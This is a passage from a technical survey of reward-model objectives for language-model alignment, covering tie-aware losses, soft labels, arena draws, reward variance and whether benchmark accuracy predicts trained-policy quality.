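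For other values of δ, the match is approximate but close. If equal responses tie a third of the time (δ = 1), the one-half label shrinks a Davidson gap of 1 to 0.66 and a gap of 3 to 1.93, or by about a third each.

The factor of two also explains an objection Edwards raises to Davidson's model. If one player beats another 48 times and loses 24 times, without draws, the estimated ratio of their strengths is 2. If the player instead has 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, the score is still 48 to 24 with draws counted as half, but Davidson's model puts the ratio at 4, because its estimate for a single pair depends only on wins and losses. Edwards finds this undesirable, since many draws suggest that two players are close in strength. The proposed remedy is to estimate the strengths first and the draw parameter afterwards, which is consistent with counting a draw as half a win. Expressed as reward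 differences, which are the logarithms of these ratios, the two estimates are 0.69 and 1.39. If ties are equally common throughout a dataset, the discrepancy is only a change of unit, so Edwards's objection matters only where some kinds of comparison produce more ties than others.

#### How much information the half label keeps

The one-half label might still waste information if annotators follow Rao–Kupper, for which it is the wrong likelihood. Fisher information gives the size of the loss. The table shows how much a single comparison reveals about the reward gap, with ν = 3:

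| True gap | Ties allowed, Rao–Kupper likelihood | Ties allowed, one-half label | Forced choice, faint impression | Forced choice, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.267 | 0.197 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.198 | 0.105 | 0.110 |

The half label keeps at least 95% of the information at these gaps. Allowing ties matters much more than how the loss treats them, even if annotators who are forced to choose follow a faint impression. The half label fits Davidson's model even better because, as Firth and colleagues note, the likelihood depends on an item's results only through its wins plus half its ties, along with the total number of ties.

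### Soft labels for more than three grades

One half is a special case of a soft label, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose to train on

$$L = -Z\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where Z is 1 if the first response is better, 0.5 for a tie, and perhaps 0.75 for "slightly better". Their only assumption is that labels are unbiased, meaning that the average Z for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response. They suggest telling annotators outright that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer this response. It's doubtful whether annotators can judge that, but a stated percentage at least gives the label a definite meaning.

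Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. Binary labels are then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 0.16. Labels of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 have the same average but a variance of only 0.06. Because the loss is linear in Z, both kinds of label lead to the same reward model with unlimited data. With limited data, the less noisy labels should do better. The paper proves a version of this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Soft labels that satisfy the assumption never have a higher complexity than binary ones.

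To test this, the team used the 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the annotator for about 80,000 pairs. Its scores gave a choice probability for each pair, from which they drew labels with two, three or five levels. They then fine-tuned two small models on each version, five times each. Average accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |
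| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Adding the tie produced most of the improvement, but accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data hardly differed between the versions (93.3 to 93.8% for Llama). The labels are also unbiased by construction, as assumed, and the binary labels have all the noise of random draws from the choice probabilities. Having only two options would probably do less harm with human annotators who follow a faint impression.

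A second experiment kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The loss columns show how well the model predicted the annotator's probabilities, where always answering 50% would give 0.69:

| Share of ties | RewardBench, Llama | RewardBench, Gemma | Loss, Llama | Loss, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6 | 83.2 | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7 | 84.9 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5 | 82.8 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
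| 75% | 77.5 | 82.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2 | 49.3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Training only on ties fails because giving every response the same reward fits the data perfectly. Smaller shares of ties hardly changed the ranking. Liu and colleagues conclude that a certain share of ties improves the reward model, but on RewardBench the differences are mostly within the variation between runs. Ties have a much clearer effect on the predicted probabilities. Without ties, Gemma ranked 94% of held-out pairs correctly, but its predicted probabilities were far worse than a constant 50% because the gaps between its rewards were much too wide. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties fixed most of this problem. The improvement matters for KL-regularised reinforcement learning but not for best-of-N.

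The paper argues that a tie-aware likelihood is unnecessary because a reward model, unlike a football forecaster, doesn't have to predict draws and only has to capture which responses people like better. It also objects that Rao–Kupper adds a parameter that somebody has to tune, and that a version for five levels would need more of them. The point about forecasting is convincing. The one about parameters is less so, because the half label still sets the tie parameter, fixing it at the value for 50% ties. Extra thresholds also don't have to be tuned by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues extend Rao–Kupper's idea to several strengths of preference, using thresholds learned in training along with the rewards.

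### Ties in translation and summarisation

Chen and colleagues ran the most careful test of tie-aware losses on language models, again with direct preference optimization. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote several English versions of each Chinese or French sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them. The best and worst translations of a sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 for French. For summarisation, they treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as tied, which gave about 14,000 tied pairs.

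They trained policies with ordinary DPO, both with and without the tied pairs, and with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of the DPO loss on all the pairs. When ordinary DPO included the tied pairs, they treated the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner. They varied β and compared the policies' quality at each distance from the reference policy.

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the policies worse at nearly every KL divergence from the reference model. With either tie-aware loss, the policies were about as good as those from ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and their KL divergence was smaller. The tie-aware losses also produced more similar rewards for tied translations in held-out data. With β = 0.1, DPO trained on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average reward gap near zero, but the standard deviation was 13, so it often gave very different rewards to translations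 of practically equal quality. The standard deviation was 1.3 with Rao–Kupper and 2.0 with Davidson.

The paper has no separate run with ties labelled one half, but its Davidson runs are practically equivalent. Chen and colleagues used the setting for 50% ties, at which Davidson's loss is twice the half-label loss with the gap halved. In DPO the gap is β times a difference of log-probability ratios, so halving it is the same as halving β. Doubling the loss makes practically no difference because they used the RMSProp optimiser, which rescales gradients by their recent size. Since the comparison covers a range of β, the Davidson results are also results for ordinary DPO with ties labelled one half.

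On this reading, the experiment compares the half label with a different tie-aware likelihood, Rao–Kupper, and finds no clear winner. The policies reached similar quality. When each model used its own formula to classify held-out pairs as clear or tied, Rao–Kupper got 73.1% right and Davidson 73.8%. The benefit came from marking the pairs as tied in training, which the half label also does.

The ties in this test came from metrics and reward models, not from people. Chen and colleagues write that there was no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties, because annotation guidelines usually don't allow them.

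### A tie-aware loss for video

Video is one field where tie-aware losses have become popular. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model from Tencent that scores a video in the generator's compressed internal representation, without decoding it into pixels. According to the paper, the model uses Bradley–Terry with ties. On the benchmark from the video study that compared ratings with choices, the model got 72.2% right when the test included ties and 86.6% when it didn't. The strongest earlier model that scores pixels got 61.3% and 73.6%.

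These numbers are weak evidence about the tie term's effect, because the paper doesn't compare its loss with plain Bradley–Terry, and its stated overall objective contains only ordinary Bradley–Terry terms. The new part of that objective is a cap on the reward gap for easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one. Removing the cap lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 62.2%, so the cap accounts for most of the lead over the earlier model. The cap resembles a tie in that both stop a pair from pushing its two rewards apart indefinitely.

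### What draws mean in chatbot arenas

Voters in chatbot arenas can declare a draw, and do so in 30 to 40% of comparisons, so arenas have the human ties that preference datasets lack. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a draw shows that two language models are equally good. They took about 160,000 votes from three datasets in chronological order, predicted each result from the current ratings, and then updated the ratings. Skipping the updates after draws improved predictions by a relative 0.5 to 3%, depending on the rating system, and by 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. They still scored the predictions for draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference.

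Draws were more closely related to the question than to the gap between the two models' ratings. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on questions with a difficulty of 0, and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. The frequency of draws hardly varied with the rating gap, except that draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps. Tang and colleagues recommend reconsidering what draws mean in rating systems and taking the question into account.

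Reward models should not ignore ties, even if arena ratings do. An arena rates a language model over all questions, so a draw on an easy arithmetic question is weak evidence of which model is better in general. A reward model scores particular answers to that question, so if two answers are both right, they should get the same score, and the tie is a correct label.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, find another source of draws in 1.8 million arena votes. Voters declared a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, and in 35% between unrelated models. Pairs of models that word their answers alike tied more often. But when voters did pick a winner between related models, they agreed on it more than the Bradley–Terry scores predict. The paper measures this with a multiplier on the score gap, where 1 is the value for unrelated models, and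 the result depends on how one treats the ties:

| Pair of models | Ties dropped | Davidson | Ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| Same laboratory | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

Related models tie more often, but the verdicts in their other votes are clearer. Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls their scores together and partly hides those clearer verdicts. In this analysis, Davidson's model has a separate tie parameter for each kind of pair, so it can represent both frequent ties and clear verdicts. A correction with four to six parameters predicted held-out votes better than plain Bradley–Terry, mostly because it modelled ties, but the leaderboard order barely changed.

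A tie-aware likelihood could have a similar advantage in reward modeling. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that preference data mix pairs from the same policy, which are near-copies, with pairs from different models. If equal answers tie 50% of the time on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, the half label turns a Davidson gap of 1 into a gap of 0.50 on an easy question and 0.80 on a hard one. A tie parameter that depended on the prompt would remove this difference. The tests by Liu, Ge and Zhu and by Chen and colleagues couldn't show this benefit because their tie-aware losses used a single fixed tie parameter.

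But it isn't obvious that a developer should remove it. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer the clean text in Whitfill and Slocum's spelling mistake example and 40 call it a tie, dropping the ties leaves 60 unanimous votes, for which the best Bradley–Terry gap is infinite. With half labels, the clean text scores 0.8 and the gap is 1.39. The 40 annotators who chose a tie indicated that the mistake hardly matters to them, which a forced choice would not have recorded. If easy questions produce more ties because the difference between two good answers matters little, the smaller gap may be more useful for training a policy.

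## Does the objective that ranks better also give a better policy?

Most comparisons of objectives stop at the reward model, because training a policy takes much more compute. Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model in 8 hours on a node of eight GPUs, while their best policy took 64 hours. The table below lists what the main comparisons measured. It includes *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), which compares regression with classification for models that score single steps of a solution. Regression did better when the labels had three levels, which the classifier had to merge into two, but the methods were nearly equal with two-level labels.

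| Study | What differed | Accuracy | Best-of-N | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Classifier or Bradley–Terry | no | N = 500 | no |
| *Skywork-Reward* | Eight losses | yes | no | no |
| *When Distance Distracts* | Weight of each pair | yes | N up to 402 | no |
| Lee and colleagues | Ratings or their differences | no | N = 1,000 | no |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Ratings or choices | yes | no | no |
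| Afsharrad and colleagues | Use of strength labels | yes | no | no |
| *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* | Regression or classification | benchmark scores | no | no |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Symmetric or logistic loss | on digits | no | yes, without a reward model |
| Chen and colleagues | Treatment of ties | no | no | yes, without a reward model |
| Xu and colleagues | Ratings or choices | no | no | yes, but the labels came from different tasks |
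| Wang and colleagues | Ratings, choices or both | yes | no | yes, but the base models differed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Choices with or without ratings | yes | N up to 405 | yes, but one side had more labels |
| Jian and colleagues | Bradley–Terry or written judgments | yes | N = 8 | yes, but not with the matched Bradley–Terry model |

None of these studies changed only the reward model's objective and then trained a policy with each version. We can't infer which objective gives the better policy from the reward models' accuracy, because policies can differ even when their reward models rank every response to a prompt identically. The log-sigmoid transformation and GOPO's rank-based advantages both leave that ranking unchanged, yet both improved reinforcement learning results.

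### The policies in HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using their best reward model, which combined ratings and choices. They also trained it with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, using that reward model, and with PPO using an older regression model, Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM. A version of GPT-4 judged all the results. MT-Bench is a grade from 1 to 10, and the other two scores are win rates against older GPT-4 models.

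| Policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena Hard | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| PPO, older regression model | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 1,506 |
| PPO, combined model | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE, combined model | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

PPO with the older regression model made the policy worse on Arena Hard than it was before PPO. This can't be attributed to the objective alone, because the older reward model and the combined one differ in several other ways. The older one started from Llama 3 and learned only from ratings, while the combined one started from Llama 3.1, learned from both ratings and choices, and used weight extrapolation. The older model scored 88.8 on RewardBench and the combined one scored 94.1. Regression on the same five ratings scored 92.4 when it started from Llama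 3.1, so the base model probably explains most of that difference.

The PPO runs differed too. The policy trained with the combined model improved in a second round of PPO, and the other policy did not. Its answers also became 13% shorter, which may have lost it some wins on Arena Hard, since its length-corrected AlpacaEval score hardly changed. A fairer test would compare policies trained with the team's regression model and scaled Bradley–Terry model, which started from the same base and scored 93.0 and 92.7 on RewardBench. The team reports no policy for either.

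The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of reward model. With the same reward model, REINFORCE beat PPO by 26 points on Arena Hard, while swapping the reward models under PPO changed the score by 9 points.

The paper contains one controlled comparison of losses, which uses DPO without a reward model. The plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, and 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval. The margins of error are almost 3 points on each, so these are ties. The scaled version, which Wang and colleagues call the best, leads by only 0.1 points on Arena Hard, and its other lead is on MT-Bench, which they also used to select checkpoints. Scaling the loss had raised the RewardBench score by 1.2 points.

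Changing the labels had a larger effect. When the team ran plain DPO on pairs made from the ratings instead of the annotators' choices, the Arena Hard score fell from 52.8 to 47.7 and the AlpacaEval score from 40.4 to 32.6.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of the rest. If all the policy's responses score nearly the same, there is little to raise or lower. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define the reward variance for a prompt as

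$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

which is the variance of the scores over responses sampled from the policy π itself. Accuracy depends on the order of the scores, and reward variance on how far apart they are.

Suppose the policy gives the user panicking about a presentation the warm answer half the time and the blunt answer half the time. A third answer, which insults the user, almost never occurs. Two reward models score the answers on the same scale from −1 to 1:

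| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50% | 1.0 | 1 |
| Blunt | 50% | 0.9 | −1 |
| Insulting | almost 0% | −1.0 | 0 |

Model A orders all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one wrong because it ranks the insult above the blunt answer. But A's reward variance is 0.0025 and B's is 1.

Let p be the probability of the warm answer and g its score minus the blunt answer's. If the policy has one adjustable logit per answer and there is no KL penalty, the log-odds of the warm answer grow at the rate

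$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2\,p(1-p)\,g$$

Getting from 50% to 90% warm answers then takes about 6.6/g units of time. This is 66 units with model A and 3.3 with model B, so training is 20 times as fast with the less accurate model. B's mistake does no harm as long as the policy doesn't produce insults.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is 400 times smaller, as in the example, this lower bound is about 7 times larger. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

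They also prove that the best reward model depends on the policy. If the policy instead produced blunt answers and insults equally often, training with model A, which scores them 1.9 points apart, would quickly get rid of the insults, while training with model B would encourage them. For best-of-N sampling, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

#### Six reward models and one policy

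To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five Bradley–Terry reward models on preference pairs labelled by a gold reward model. In some of the pairs, the responses came from the policy that they were about to train, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback. They built a sixth reward model by squeezing the gold model's scores together without changing their order. After putting all scores on a common scale, they measured the following (the models with 75% and 25% of pairs from the policy fell in between):

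| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues then trained the policy with each reward model. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The correlations with accuracy are negative partly because one of only six reward models was built to be perfectly accurate but to improve the policy slowly. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy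 needn't correlate negatively in other sets of reward models.

Surprisingly, training with a learned reward model could raise the gold reward faster in the first couple of passes than training with the gold reward model itself. But with longer training, the gold reward under a learned model levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accurate models also usually reached a given gold reward with less change from the starting policy. Variance therefore seems to matter most for how fast the gold reward rises, and accuracy for how long it keeps rising.

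### Scale, spacing and group normalisation

All five trained reward models used the Bradley–Terry objective, so the experiment doesn't compare objectives. But it suggests which of their differences should matter.

A difference in overall scale should matter little. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the learning rate and halving the KL penalty, and a developer can tune both. But multiplying the scores doesn't solve the problem of low variance. If model A's scores were 20 times as large, the warm and blunt answers would be 2 points apart, as under model B, but the insult would be 38 points below the blunt answer. A single rare insult in a batch could then outweigh all the other answers. Razin and colleagues multiplied rewards in preliminary experiments and saw the same pattern as before, which they attribute to noise in the estimated gradient growing along with the signal.

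GRPO rescales the rewards separately for each prompt, which removes the difference in speed only when the group has no outlier. In a group of four warm and four blunt answers, the warm answers get an advantage of 1 and the blunt answers −1 under both models. Replacing one blunt answer with an insult leaves the advantages of the warm and blunt answers only 0.15 apart under model A, compared with 2.16 under model B. The blunt answers even get a positive advantage under A, because the insult lowers the average. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for policies trained with GRPO.

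The remaining difference between the objectives is how they space the scores of responses that the policy actually produces. If nearly all of a strong policy's answers deserve the maximum of 4 on a 0-to-4 scale, regression trains the reward model to score them the same, whereas a Bradley–Terry model trained on forced choices still learns to separate them. The policy could therefore improve faster with Bradley–Terry late in training, when it is already good, even if regression has the higher accuracy on a benchmark.

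Razin and colleagues suggest encouraging larger margins when training the reward model. The margin version of Bradley–Terry might therefore improve a policy faster than the plain version, even though it did no better on RewardBench. The comparisons in the table at the start didn't test this.

More reward variance isn't always better. A tie-aware loss reduces variance by pulling the scores of equally good responses together, but the policy has nothing to learn from choosing between those responses. Variance can also come from errors. In a test of four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training on that model raised the reward it assigned by the most, but the gold reward did not rise correspondingly.

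### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Malik and colleagues provide the best data on whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning. They trained 17 reward models for this test, all with Bradley–Terry, and used each one to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with PPO. Before PPO, Tulu averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. They also used the reward models to select the best of 16 responses.

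Three of the 17 were bad on purpose, because the team had flipped the preference labels. Another five were mismatched with the policy. They started from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or had learned from a different set of prompts. The published scores give these correlations with accuracy on RewardBench 2:

| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
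| Without the 3 bad ones | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the 9 good, well-matched ones | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The correlation for PPO is positive only because of the three bad models. Without them it turns negative, because the mismatched models have high benchmark scores but led to weaker policies. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also did best at selecting among 16 responses, but PPO with it reached only 54.5, barely above the policy's score before training. Lowering the KL penalty for the mismatched models didn't close the gap. This fits the proof that the best reward model depends on the policy, although Malik and colleagues didn't measure reward variance.

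Among the nine well-matched models, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, while the PPO results all lay between 59.5 and 60.7. A 19-point gap in accuracy therefore had no visible effect on the policy. Most of the differences between objectives on RewardBench are only 1 or 2 points. RewardBench is a different benchmark, but such small leads are unlikely to affect a policy through better ranking. An objective could still affect the policy through how it spaces rewards, but comparing these 17 models can't test that because they all use the same loss.

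Other studies also find that standard benchmarks poorly predict how good the resulting policy will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among top reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train the same Tulu model 17 times, each time with a different reward model. Accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation between the resulting policies, but accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. So accuracy can predict the outcome of reinforcement learning when the test resembles what the policy has to do. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its benchmark, built around individual users' preferences, tracks best-of-N and PPO results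 better than other benchmarks do.

For reward models that write out their reasons, *R-Align* (2026) finds that the accuracy of the verdict alone is a weak predictor of policy performance. A score that also checks the reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with policy performance on data from HelpSteer3. A reward model that returns a single number gives no reasons to check, whatever its objective.

### Policies trained with rival reward models

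In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the ranking of the methods depended on whether the reward model was used for PPO or best-of-N sampling. They tested their joint model and two other modifications of Bradley–Terry training on unfamiliar prompts. GRM adds a text-generation loss to the Bradley–Terry loss. Its gold reward rose with PPO but fell in best-of-N sampling as N grew. ODIN learns separate rewards for quality and length. Its gold reward rose modestly in best-of-N sampling but fell with PPO. A developer who had tested only best-of-N would have chosen ODIN over GRM and got a worse policy with PPO. The joint model did well in both uses, but its additional rating labels may be part of the reason.

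Jian and colleagues trained policies with GRPO, using either their 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM or a Skywork reward model of about the same size, which had learned from choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. Skywork had the higher RewardBench score, 92.5 against 84.3. PaTaRM nevertheless led to better policies:

| Policy and test | Before training | With Skywork | With PaTaRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 40.1 | 46.7 | 49.2 |
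| Qwen2.5-7B, InfoBench | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, IFEval | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, InfoBench | 86.7 | 87.8 | 89.2 |

Both tests measure how well a model follows instructions. The result is another reason to be cautious about RewardBench, but it is weak evidence about the Bradley–Terry objective, because the two reward models had different base models and training data, and only PaTaRM writes a judgment before scoring. Jian and colleagues had a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data as PaTaRM, but they used it for best-of-8 and not for GRPO.

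### The missing experiment

A direct test would use responses that the same people have both rated and compared, as in HelpSteer2. A team would train reward models with plain Bradley–Terry, rating regression and the per-response classifier, all starting from the same base model, one closely related to the policy. Each objective would need its own tuning and at least three training runs, because runs with the same objective can differ as much as runs with different objectives.

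Each reward model would then be used to train the same policy twice, once with GRPO's normalised rewards and once with ranks instead. With three runs per objective, the three objectives would give 18 policies, about as many as Malik and colleagues trained. If the spread is similar to that among their nine well-matched reward models (a standard deviation of 0.4 points), this would be enough to detect a difference of about one point between objectives.

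The team would compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, using people or a judge not involved in training. It would also record each reward model's variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses, and run best-of-N with the same reward models. If the objectives led to different policies when trained on normalised rewards but not when trained on ranks, the likely cause would be the spacing of the scores. If the difference remained with ranks, one objective would be producing a better ordering of the policy's responses, regardless of its RewardBench score.
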